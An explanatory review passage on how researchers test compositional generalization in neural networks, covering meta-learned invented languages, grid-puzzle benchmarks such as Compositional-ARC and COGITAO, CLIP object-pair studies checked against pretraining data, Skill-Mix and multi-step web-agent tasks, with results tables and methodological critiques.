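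2. "Zup" puts the second disc between two copies of the first, so "gazzer zup fep" is green red green.
3. "Wif" repeats a disc three times, so "dax wif" is yellow yellow yellow.
4. "Kiki" swaps the two halves.

The answer is yellow yellow yellow green red green. It has six discs, and none of the 14 examples has more than four. "Gazzer" appears in those examples only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN.

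### Practice on 100,000 small languages

Lake and Baroni gave this task to people, two OpenAI models and a small Transformer they had trained by *meta-learning*, which means training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each training task, or *episode*, had its own randomly generated language. "Dax" could mean red in one episode and "repeat twice" in the next, so the network had to work out meanings from the examples instead of memorizing them. It trained on 100,000 episodes, and its roughly 1.4 million weights stayed fixed during the test.

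| 2023 results | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People (25 participants) | 80.7% |
| Meta-trained network, best run, sampled answers | 82.4% |
| Meta-trained network, best run, top answers | 100% |
| Meta-trained network, top answers, average of ten runs | 92.9% |
| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, all queries in one prompt | 58% |
| GPT-4, examples sorted by length, one query per prompt | 39% |
| GPT-4, examples in random order, all queries in one prompt | 14% |
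| GPT-3.5, examples sorted by length | 27% |

The close match between 82.4% and 80.7% is partly by design, because Lake and Baroni added wrong answers to the training data, of the same kinds that people give and about as often. The comparison with GPT-4 also needs some care, because the participants learned the functions one at a time, with feedback, while GPT-4 got all 14 examples at once. Lake and Baroni also dropped participants' answers from any stage in which the participants had failed to reproduce the examples. However, GPT-4's score of 58% came from what Lake and Baroni call an especially generous set-up, which sorted the queries by length and so partly revealed how long the answers should be. Adding five complete practice episodes to the prompt didn't help.

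Lake and Baroni also applied meta-learning to SCAN and COGS by shuffling the meanings of the existing words from episode to episode. Accuracy rose from 0.7% to 99.8% on SCAN's "jump" split, and it rose from 93.9% to 99.1% on the 18 lexical types of COGS. The network got nothing right on SCAN's length split or the three structural types of COGS. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-trained network also did well on pairs of colours and animals that its examples did not include.

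### How new is a new language?

For a network trained on 100,000 invented languages, another language of the same kind may be ordinary. Lake and Baroni largely concede this, concluding that their method works when the new episode as a whole is in-distribution with respect to the training episodes, even if the test items are out-of-distribution with respect to the examples in that episode. For example, an answer of six discs is longer than any in the 14 examples, but the training episodes included answers of up to eight. Lake and Baroni's training for SCAN and COGS changed what the words meant but did not add longer commands or new sentence structures, and the network failed completely on tests that required them.

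Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how much Lake and Baroni's 200 validation languages overlapped with the training languages. They found that 179 used a set of functions that had already occurred together in training, though not necessarily with the same words. A network could do well on these by recognizing a familiar set of functions and then working out which word names which function. This criticism does not apply to the language that people learned, because Lake and Baroni had kept its set of three functions out of training, whatever words named them, though each function could occur separately.

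Woydt and colleagues also ran the best network repeatedly on Lake and Baroni's test languages and found some on which it did badly, with its three lowest scores at 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst case, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but several other examples showed what "thrice" meant, so a careful reader could have separated the two. These scores are outliers, since a typical run averaged 95% on the validation languages, but a system that had fully mastered the rules would not have scored so low.

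Lake and Baroni tested 26 functions that had never occurred in training, such as one that turns discs A and B into BBBABBAB, and the best networks applied them with over 99% accuracy. But these functions came from the same template as the training functions. Every training language had exactly four colour words and three functions, and every function produced between two and eight discs, so a new function could repeat a disc five times but not nine. The result is therefore compatible with Goodale and Mascarenhas's report that the same kind of network struggles with rules even slightly outside its training distribution.

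*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such limits. It argues that meta-training gives networks useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a general preference for simple rules. If so, a network should do well on tasks where its mechanisms apply and poorly on tasks just beyond them.

The objection is right about the level of the task, but it doesn't mean the network was only recalling answers. The meanings changed with every episode, so the network had to get them from the prompt and then combine them. It had learned a procedure for one family of languages. The participants reached 80.7% without any practice languages, although they brought a lifetime of experience with language and instructions.

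### Three clues and three transformations

A split can also withhold combinations at the level of training tasks. *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou et al., 2025) does this, extending Lake and Baroni's method from words to shapes. Its puzzles are modelled on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second.

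Each puzzle uses 10 × 10 grids and three clues: an object's shape, its colour, and the presence of a particular second object. Each clue triggers one transformation. In one puzzle, the object makes a quarter turn clockwise because of its shape, moves one cell right because of its colour, and extends one cell left because of the second object. Twelve examples show each clue alone and each pair of clues, twice each. The test grid combines all three clues.

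Suppose the object is a horizontal bar in row 3, columns 4 to 6. The quarter turn around the top left corner makes it a vertical bar in column 4, rows 3 to 5. The move shifts it to column 5, and the extension adds the cells to its left, making a block two cells wide and three high. If the extension came before the turn, the result would be a vertical line of four cells, so the solver also needs the paired examples to see which order is right.

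The five types of transformation (moving, rotating, reflecting, extending and recolouring) make ten possible sets of three. Mondorf and colleagues trained on eight sets and tested on the other two. Each pair of types belongs to three sets, so every pair still occurred in training. Only the full sets of three and the particular shapes and colours that served as clues were new in the tests.

Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with 5.7 million weights on about 83,000 puzzles. It got 78.3% of the test grids exactly right in the main split and 86.7% on average over four splits. When they removed the examples of single clues from the puzzles, average accuracy was 75.3%, but without the paired examples it fell to 21.0%. They suggest that combining three transformations directly is harder than building on pairs. The missing information about order may also have contributed to the drop.

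A network given ordinary training on individual grids, with the same clues and transformations throughout, fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored 0% on new sets of three. It had only 1,260 training grids and 20 test grids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of meta-learning.

Mondorf and colleagues also gave the puzzles to language models, with the grids written as rows of digits. As a control, they replaced the twelve examples with three that showed the combination being tested.

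| 2025 results | Combination shown in the examples | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| ARC specialist, 8 billion weights | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| ARC specialist, further trained on the test puzzles' examples | not tested | 78.2% |
| Meta-trained network, 5.7 million weights | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The ARC specialist comes from the team that won the 2024 ARC Prize, a competition for solving such puzzles. *Test-time training*, a brief round of fine-tuning on the twelve examples of each test puzzle, raised its score from 0.7% to 78.2%. These examples include pairs of transformations but not all three together. In most of the remaining errors, the specialist applied two transformations and left out the third.

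### New pairs of transformations: COGITAO

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a generator for a much larger family of grid puzzles. The generator can apply 28 transformations, such as rotating, cropping or duplicating an object, in any order, which gives 784 sequences of two transformations and over 17 million of five. The model receives a code that specifies which transformations to apply.

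They first trained four kinds of small network from scratch, without meta-learning. On pairs of transformations seen in training, the networks solved 17–81% of new grids. On unseen pairs, none solved more than 0.1%, even when training included each transformation by itself. More examples of the same transformations did not help, just as more images of the same combinations had not helped the classifiers that Uselis and colleagues trained.

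Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues then tested language models with five solved examples in the prompt. They described the transformations either by name ("translate up") or by an arbitrary code ("t1"), whose meaning the model had to work out. The table shows how many of 50 grids the two best models got right, according to the February 2026 version of the paper. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025.

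| Test item | o3, names | o3, codes | Gemini 3 Pro preview, names | Gemini 3 Pro preview, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair that also occurs in the examples | 19 | 13 | 39 | 28 |
| New pair | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| New, longer sequence | 6 | 13 | 24 | 15 |
| Same transformation, larger grid | 19 | 24 | 34 | 36 (of 49) |
| Same transformation, more objects | 13 | 15 | 33 | 39 |

With names, Gemini's score fell from 39 to 14 when the pair was new. With codes, it fell from 28 to 18, a smaller drop that is close to what chance could produce with 50 items. With names, Gemini also did better on new longer sequences than on new pairs, so the number of steps can't be the only source of difficulty. The items in different rows don't all use the same transformations, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues note that some transformations may be easier than others.

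### Recombination or reading the grid?

Layout strongly affected the results of Xu and colleagues' grid test, probably because language models read a grid as a line of text. The low scores on Compositional-ARC and COGITAO might therefore have little to do with models' ability to recombine familiar parts.

The control in Compositional-ARC shows that this can't be the full explanation. GPT-4o scored only 22.3% even when the examples showed the right combination, which suggests that it had trouble with the grids. But o3-mini got 64.0% of those grids right and the ARC specialist got 95.7%, and both fell below 1% on new combinations. The COGITAO results point the same way. A larger grid should be harder to read, yet Gemini solved 34 of the 50 items with larger grids and only 14 of those with new pairs. In Compositional-ARC, adding an image of the grids to the text lowered the scores of both models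 tested this way, although this may only mean that the models made poor use of images.

Recombination may not explain the rest of the drop, because the two tests also differ in other ways. The control gives three examples of one rule, while the main test gives twelve examples covering six rules, and the model has to work out which clue triggers which transformation before it can combine any of them. The ARC specialist had trained on puzzles whose examples all follow one rule, so the format may have misled it. The prompt also required models to return only the final grid, so GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash could not write out intermediate steps, though o3-mini could reason before answering.

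COGITAO names its transformations, which leaves a model much less to work out from the examples, but Gemini still got only 14 new pairs right. A name can still leave details open. "Pad", for example, doesn't specify which colour to use, and five examples may not be enough to work out every missing detail. A cleaner test would describe each transformation in full, check that the model can carry out each one separately, and only then test the combination.

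Lake and Baroni's word task involves no grids, so it avoids the problem of reading them, but its scores for general language models date from 2023. General language models released in 2026 seem to have no published scores on any of the three tests, so we don't know how current models would do. New puzzles are easy to produce, and *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) describes a generator that makes thousands of them by recombining a grid layout, a rule for selecting objects and an action to perform on them.

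*BDH-CQ* (2026) tests a specialized model on related puzzles. The model reasons in its internal states instead of writing out its steps. When the examples in the prompt defined a new substitution of colours, the model applied it correctly to all 96 test sequences. It did worse when the test sequences were longer than the examples. When it had to put eight items in order after seeing only shorter examples, it solved none of 24 test problems. With one added example of length eight, it solved 12 of the same 24. On a nesting task, adding an example at the full depth raised the number solved only from 15 to 16.

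## Object pairs checked against the pretraining data: CLIP

Tests with invented words and puzzles guarantee that a combination is new, but they don't show how well a model recombines the everyday things it learned about in pretraining. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP models on object pairs that they checked against the pretraining data. CLIP models turn images and captions into vectors, and learn to give each image a vector close to that of its own caption. They can then find the image that best fits a text, or the text that best fits an image. OpenAI has not released the data behind its original CLIP, so the researchers used versions trained on public collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images.

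### Counting 945 objects

The test items came from two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K. In the text-to-image task, the model gets a caption and must find the matching photograph in the collection. In the image-to-text task, it gets the photograph and must find the caption. In the main results, an answer counts as correct if the match is among the model's top ten results.

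Wiedemer and colleagues selected the new combinations in three steps:

1. They took a list of 945 nouns from the captions of the two test collections.
2. They counted how many pretraining images contained each object. An image counted only if its caption had the noun and an automatic image tagger, RAM++, also found the object in the picture.
3. They kept the test items whose objects had each occurred at least once in pretraining, but never all in the same image.

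Each pretraining collection therefore has its own set of new combinations, and larger collections generally have fewer. New combinations made up 17–44% of the items in the text-to-image task and 89–98% in the image-to-text task. The image-to-text share was higher because photographs contain many background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

Accuracy on new combinations was close to accuracy on known ones in the text-to-image task. The gap was somewhat larger in the image-to-text task, but accuracy was still high. This held across different network types and sizes, and for a model trained on 30 million computer-generated images.

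### Why the rarest object matters most

Wiedemer and colleagues could also predict accuracy from how often each object occurred in pretraining, without using how often the objects occurred together. For an item with n objects that occur f₁, f₂, …, fₙ times, they took the geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

If one object occurs 1,000,000 times and the other 100 times, their geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000. The ordinary average would be 500,050, which hides how rare the second object is. Accuracy rose steadily with the geometric mean and levelled off only in the best models, which were already close to 100%.

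They chose this average because they assumed that a model's success on a pair depends on how well it knows each object separately. Imagine a simple search engine that looks for pictures of a dog and then discards those without a surfboard. If its success on one object is independent of its success on the other, then

P(finds the pair) = P(recognizes the dog) × P(recognizes the surfboard).

If a model recognizes the dog 90% of the time and the surfboard 20% of the time, the result is 18%. Better recognition of dogs could raise it to 20% at most, so the surfboard is what limits it. The rarer object also matters more in the earlier example, where another 1,000 images of it would raise the average from 10,000 to about 33,000, while another 1,000 of the common one would raise it only to about 10,005. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore recommend balancing how often objects occur when assembling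 training data.

They conclude that CLIP learns to recognize objects independently of one another, even though the training images often show the same objects together. This is a real form of generalization, but the search engine in the example achieves it without using any information about how the dog and the surfboard are related. The test requires a model to recognize familiar parts in new combinations, but it hardly requires a rule for combining them.

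### Missed objects and partly familiar combinations

Captions can leave things out, as in the count of adjectives and nouns in LAION-400M, and here the tagger can also miss an object. A pair can then be counted as new even though it appears in the pretraining images.

The criterion is also fairly weak for items with three or more objects. A photograph of a dog, a frisbee and an umbrella counts as a new combination if no training image contained all three, even if thousands showed a dog with a frisbee. Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how to account for such partial matches.

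Partial matches between test and training pictures can make a large difference to accuracy. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image models on pictures with several labelled properties, such as size, shape and colour. They kept the amount and variety of training data constant and changed how many properties a test picture had to share with its nearest training picture. In most cases, accuracy rose with the number of shared properties. A small blue cube is easier for a model that has seen small cubes, blue cubes and small blue balls than for one that has seen only pictures that each have just one of the three properties.

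### Unusual company lowers accuracy

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that combinations do matter to CLIP. They measured how strongly two words are associated in the captions of LAION-400M by their *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))].

If "dog" and "lawn" each occur in 1% of captions, we would expect both in 0.01% of captions by chance. If they occur together in 0.1%, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is positive. If they occur together in only 0.001%, the PMI is negative. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, a low PMI means the pair is unusual, whether or not its words are rare.

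Qu and Xie used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs, each with an ImageNet object and one other thing. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M had to name the ImageNet object. It was 14 percentage points less accurate on the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than on the 5% with the highest, a relative drop of about 30%. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and still 13.4 points for the largest.

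The image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would also lower the scores. To reduce this problem, Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of another object onto real photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Fine-tuning on such edited photographs reduced it to 1 point on other edited photographs, but hardly changed the effect of PMI on scores for the generated images, so the model had not learned to handle unusual pairs in general.

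These results are compatible with those of Wiedemer and colleagues. Finding a photograph among the top ten is a more lenient test than naming an object at the first attempt, and Qu and Xie compared the two extremes of a scale rather than comparing pairs that had occurred with those that hadn't. CLIP can evidently recognize familiar objects in a new combination, but less reliably when the objects rarely appear together.

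### Which object is red?

A photograph of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same objects and colours as one of a blue cube and a red ball. To tell them apart, a model has to connect each colour with the right object, which researchers call *binding*. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only objects. They expect the results to extend to some other combinations, such as a single object with a property, but warn that binding with several objects may be less predictable.

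CLIP models do badly on several tests of this kind. In Winoground, the model has to match two captions to two pictures, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. Guessing would get 16.7% of the items fully right. *CompoSET* (2026) reports 10.5% for a large CLIP model trained on the two-billion-image collection LAION-2B. The same model scored 0.5% on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations such as "on" and "under", and 32.0% on ColorSwap, where the colours change places. A model can score below chance on such tests by preferring the same caption for both pictures. The tests don't require the combinations to be new, so a model can fail even if it has seen both arrangements.

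*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that CLIP's binding does not extend to new combinations of properties. Small models with the same two-part design, trained on descriptions of artificial scenes, recognized objects with new combinations almost perfectly if they had seen enough other combinations. They needed to see about half of the possible objects in training when there were 400, and about 30% when there were 2,500 or more. They needed a much smaller share to recognize the separate properties.

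### Changing the training data on purpose

A search of existing data can show correlation but not causation, so Uselis and colleagues changed the data themselves. Their finding that more images of the same combinations don't help comes from an experiment with three values for each of two properties and only one trained pair per value. With 30,000 images instead of 7,500, accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60–80% lower than on trained ones. If every circle is red and every red thing is a circle, a model can't tell which label refers to shape and which to colour, however many red circles it sees.

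Uselis and colleagues also measured how much variety a network needs in its training data. With less than about 10% of all pairs in training, accuracy on unseen pairs was at chance. It was 60–80% with a quarter to three quarters of the pairs, and above 90% on most datasets with more than that. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they used the test scores to choose which stage of training to evaluate. More values per property also improved accuracy when the total number of images stayed the same. But that experiment left out only one pair per value, so the share of pairs in training also rose, from two thirds with three values to nine tenths with ten, which may explain part of the improvement.

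They also tested pretrained models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. For each property value, they used two pairs to estimate its vector, then classified unseen pairs with these vectors. The best model for each dataset exceeded 90% on at least one property, but none was perfect on everything. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of combination in realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. They withheld certain combinations from training and trained from scratch image encoders, which turn a picture into vectors. An answer was correct only if it named everything required in the picture. All encoders scored above 99% on familiar combinations.

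| New in the test | Share of pictures in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background (a penguin in a desert) | 26% | 0–8% |
| Animal and texture or colour (a blue elephant) | 63% | 53–65% |
| Two animals (a rhinoceros and a caribou) | 50% | 96–99.9% |

Brady and colleagues argue that scores for pairs of animals are high because the animals never overlap, so each part of the picture depends on only one of them. Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of the gap between backgrounds and textures, but not the high scores for animal pairs, which had fewer training pictures than textures did. If Brady and colleagues are right, Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on one of the easier kinds of combination, though objects in real photographs do sometimes overlap.

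Pretrained encoders did much better on new backgrounds, and those with more pretraining data generally gained more. The pattern for textures was similar but weaker. As Brady and colleagues acknowledge, the encoders also differed in design and training method, so it isn't clear how much of this is due to the amount of data. An encoder trained on web images may also have seen some of the withheld combinations.

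Training on generated pictures was another remedy, besides more pretraining. Brady and colleagues trained a second network, a decoder, to turn the encoder's vectors back into pictures. They mixed vectors from different pictures, used the decoder to generate pictures from the mixtures, and trained the encoder on those pictures. Accuracy on new backgrounds rose from 7.9% to 83.4% without additional real images.

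### Searching the text behind a language model

The closest equivalent for language models is *Black Big Boxes* (Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues, 2024), a study of adjective order. English speakers prefer "large wooden box" to "wooden large box", and the study examined whether models also get the order right for adjectives they have never seen together. It used the Pythia models, whose training text, The Pile, is public. Of 9,396 adjective pairs from ordinary English, only 39 were missing from The Pile, too few for a reliable test.

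Jumelet and colleagues avoided this problem by testing copies of the models saved during training. They knew which text each copy had been trained on, so they could identify the pairs it had not yet seen in either order. At their best, the models gave the natural order a higher probability for about 85% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell later in training, probably because the remaining pairs were harder. This is good evidence of generalization, but it concerns word order, not the meaning of the combinations.

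In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) asked models about the meaning of adjective–noun pairs, such as whether a fake crowd is still a crowd. They searched C4 for the pairs because the models' training data were not public, and 180 of the 798 pairs did not occur in it. Most models did about as well on these pairs as on frequent ones. However, one of the scoring methods was so lenient that giving a fixed answer for each type of adjective did nearly as well as the best model. The stricter test, in which a short story determined the correct answer, included only six pairs missing from C4.

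A model might answer such questions by analogy, for example by treating a fake handbag like a fake watch. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) tested simple programs that work this way. The programs did well overall, but only because they had memorized the known pairs, and they did poorly on pairs missing from C4. Simple analogy therefore probably doesn't explain the language models' success.

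Using one collection in place of another is reasonable for estimating how common a pair is. Qu and Xie found nearly the same effect of PMI in a model built on OpenAI's CLIP, although they counted the words in LAION-400M. The substitution is riskier for deciding that a pair never occurred, because a single overlooked document would make that conclusion wrong. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, reduced this risk for questions that join two facts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents for any that mentioned the answer along with the person or place in the question, then checked their main result with Google searches.

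Even a complete search can miss the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such duplicates in the open training data of the language model Olmo 3, searching 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later stages. They found at least one training example with essentially the same content for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks. None of the standard filters they tried, most of which look for matching text, removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Finding no matches is therefore better evidence that a pair of nouns is absent from the data than that a whole problem is, because people can phrase a problem in many ways. For combinations of many parts, a tester can also argue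 without searching that there are too many possible combinations for all of them to have occurred in the data.

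## More familiar parts at once: Skill-Mix and web tasks

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can write a short text that shows k different language skills at once. The tester can make the test harder by raising k. The test is based on the argument that there are too many combinations of many skills for the training data to contain them all.

### Five skills in four sentences

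Skill-Mix uses 101 skills and 100 topics. The skills include metaphor, the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from a question) and the statistical syllogism, which applies what is true of most cases to a particular one. Each skill has an entry or listing in Wikipedia, so it very likely appeared in the model's training data. A program picks k skills and a topic at random. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, writes a text of at most k − 1 sentences, and may revise it once.

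In one item, the topic was duelling and the skills were metaphor, statistical syllogism, everyday physics and self-serving bias. GPT-4 wrote a boast in which a duellist calls the fight a dance with steel and says victory is as certain as the fall of an object. The duellist claims to be nimble, since most duellists of such reputation are, and says only uneven ground could cause a loss. The text was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when asked to recheck it. When Yu and colleagues tried items with four skills themselves, they took more than seven minutes per item on average.

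A second language model grades the text. It gives one point for each skill and one each for keeping to the topic, making sense and respecting the length limit, so the maximum is k + 3. It grades every text three times, and a majority vote decides each point. The tested model writes three texts for each combination, and the best one counts. The table shows how often models got full marks when GPT-4 was the grader. The stricter version leaves out 17 skills that are common in web text and gives no point for a skill that the text mentions by name.

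| | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |

The scores depend heavily on the grader. At k = 2, LLaMA-2-70B scored 90% when it graded itself and 28% when GPT-4 graded it. At k = 5, GPT-4 scored 63% when LLaMA-2-70B graded it and 36% when it graded itself. Yu and colleagues checked samples by hand and judged GPT-4 the more reliable grader. In a small trial, GPT-4's grades differed from the average of five human graders about as much as the humans differed from one another.

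At k = 6, GPT-4 still showed about five of the six skills on average, so most of its failures were near misses. The length limit doesn't explain the decline, because it loosens as k rises, from one sentence for two skills to five sentences for six. Most of the skills can have their own sentence, as long as the whole text makes sense. Combining skills in Skill-Mix therefore depends less on following a rule than combining words in SCAN, where a word such as "after" changes the order of everything else.

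### Training on pairs and triples

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. They fine-tuned two such models on 13,957 GPT-4 texts that had received full marks and showed one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. Other skills, such as logic and everyday physics, appeared only on their own, much as "jump" does in SCAN, although the pretraining data probably included them combined with others. The table gives the share of full marks on combinations of these other skills.

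| Fine-tuning texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, single skills | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, single skills | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B, one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Both models improved at k = 4 and k = 5, though they had trained on texts that combined at most three skills. Better knowledge of individual skills explains little of LLaMA-2's improvement. Training on single skills raised its score for one skill from 46% to 87%, but hardly helped it combine three. Training on texts with more skills also helped more than training on a larger number of simpler texts. LLaMA-2 scored 11% at k = 4 on the full list of skills after training on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three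 skills, compared with 1% after training on about 10,000 texts with at most two.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general "meta-skill" of combining skills. The transfer to other skills supports this, but the models may partly have learned what a good Skill-Mix answer looks like, such as how to fit several devices into a few sentences. GPT-4 also wrote the training texts and graded the results. A second grader, Claude 3 Opus, gave higher scores, but its scores also showed the improvement.

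### Could the training data contain every combination?

A hundred skills allow about 75 million sets of five, and with 100 topics that makes 7.5 billion combinations. A collection of 10 trillion tokens contains about 200 billion passages of 50 tokens, or roughly 27 for every combination. Even with six skills there are 119 billion combinations, still fewer than the number of passages. The argument therefore also depends on the skills being so rare that hardly any passage shows five of them together.

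Yu and colleagues estimated how rare they are. They had GPT-4 judge random three-sentence passages from RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Without the common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. RedPajama has at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages with k given skills and a given topic is at most

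0.0144^k × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000.

The formula allows, on average, up to about 0.07 passages per combination of five skills and 0.001 per combination of six, so no more than about 7% of the five-skill combinations should occur in the collection. GPT-4 got full marks on 12% in the stricter version. Even if those successes included every combination in the collection, the other 5 percentage points, more than a third of the successes, would have to come from new combinations. For two skills, the formula allows up to 23,000 passages per combination, so a test of pairs, such as pairs of mathematical skills, needs another way to ensure the combinations are new.

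The margin for five skills is thin. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training data, which may well have exceeded 1.2 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues put the figure at 11% for 2 trillion tokens, almost as high as GPT-4's score. For 10 trillion it would be 57%. The case for six skills is stronger, because even with 10 trillion tokens the figure is only 0.8%, compared with GPT-4's score of 8%. But these scores rest on very few texts. Yu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of each size, and only about 39 of those with five skills and 32 of those with six would be expected to contain no common skill. If they obtained the stricter scores by filtering the original 100, GPT-4 had about five successes with five skills and three with six.

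The assumption that skills occur independently is a bigger weakness, and Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs. If the skills all occurred only in the same half of passages, perhaps those that argue a point or tell a story, two given skills would occur together twice as often as the formula predicts, but five would occur together 16 times as often and six 32 times as often. The argument would then fail for five skills, and with 10 trillion tokens it would fail for six as well.

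A new combination can be partly familiar, as in the CLIP study, which checked novelty by searching the data. By the same formula, up to five passages could be expected to contain the topic and any given four of the five skills, so a model might only have to add one skill to a combination from its training data. The calculation makes it plausible that GPT-4 wrote some texts with new combinations of skills, but it doesn't prove that any particular text has one.

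### From three to eight components on a web page

On web pages, a program can check whether an agent has done every part of a task, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced CompWoB, a set of 50 such tasks. Each combines two to eight tasks from MiniWoB, an older collection of simple simulated pages. An agent might have to tick some boxes, then enter a password, then close a dialog window.

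Prompted agents, mostly running on GPT-3.5, averaged 94.0% on single tasks but only 24.9% on combinations. The best agent using GPT-4 reached 56.0% on combinations. Smaller models fine-tuned on single tasks fell less, from 85.4% to 54.8%. Some of the prompted agents' drop may be due to missing examples, since two of the three prompting methods had worked examples for at most two of the components. When the instruction named the steps in reverse order ("do B, after doing A"), the fine-tuned models' average fell further, to 31.0%.

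CompWoB had few tasks with more than five components, so in *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator that combines base tasks from a set of ten, such as logging in, reading a value from a table and choosing from a list. Their version, CompWoB+, has 100 tasks for each number of components from three to eight. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each model receives the page's HTML and must write out all the actions.

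| | 3 components | 8 components | 8, if errors were independent | 8, with the paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 19% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 46% | 92% | 88% |

### Worse than independent errors

Some decline is inevitable, because errors add up as they did in long SCAN answers. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the standard formula for N steps that each fail independently with probability ε:

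success = (1 − ε)^N.

Qwen3-8B's 85% success rate with three components implies a rate of about 94.7% for each one. At that rate, it would succeed about 65% of the time with eight components, but it scored 19%, which implies only 81% per component. For GPT-4o-mini, the implied rate per component falls from 99% to 91%. Both models therefore became less reliable on each component as the number of components grew.

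Chance probably doesn't explain the drop. With 100 items, Qwen3-8B's true success rate at three components might be as low as 77%, but that would still predict 49% at eight. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than it would be with 100 independent items, because each size had only ten distinct tasks, with ten random variants of each. A single hard component wouldn't explain the drop either. If the model failed one of the ten base tasks half the time and never failed the others, its success rate on random sets without repeats would be 85% at three components and 60% at eight.

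GPT-4's results on Skill-Mix show a similar pattern. It scored 36% with five skills, compared with the 86% predicted from its score of 94% with two. The prediction drops to about 64% after accounting for the fact that only the best of three texts counts.

Errors can also accumulate more slowly than the formula predicts. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of language models have to cut the right wires with the help of a manual. They succeeded in 79% of episodes that required one cut. The formula therefore predicts 31% for five cuts, but the teams succeeded in 52%. After the first cut, a team can reuse the way it has learned to communicate. A CompWoB+ task offers less opportunity for this, since logging in doesn't teach a model how to read a table.

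*SWE-IF* (2025), a test of how well models follow instructions about code, attributes the steep decline in its scores to the multiplication of success rates alone. Most of the advanced models it tested scored below 50 when they had to satisfy three or more instructions at once. The formula predicts roughly this for a model that follows a single instruction 80% of the time, which would satisfy three at once in 51% of cases. A steep decline therefore shows that combining parts is difficult in itself only if the success rate falls below the product of the rates for the parts.

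### Longer pages and more buttons

Even a drop below that product could have other causes. Going from three components to eight also makes the instruction and the page longer, the model has to write more actions, and it may have to distinguish several buttons labelled "Submit".

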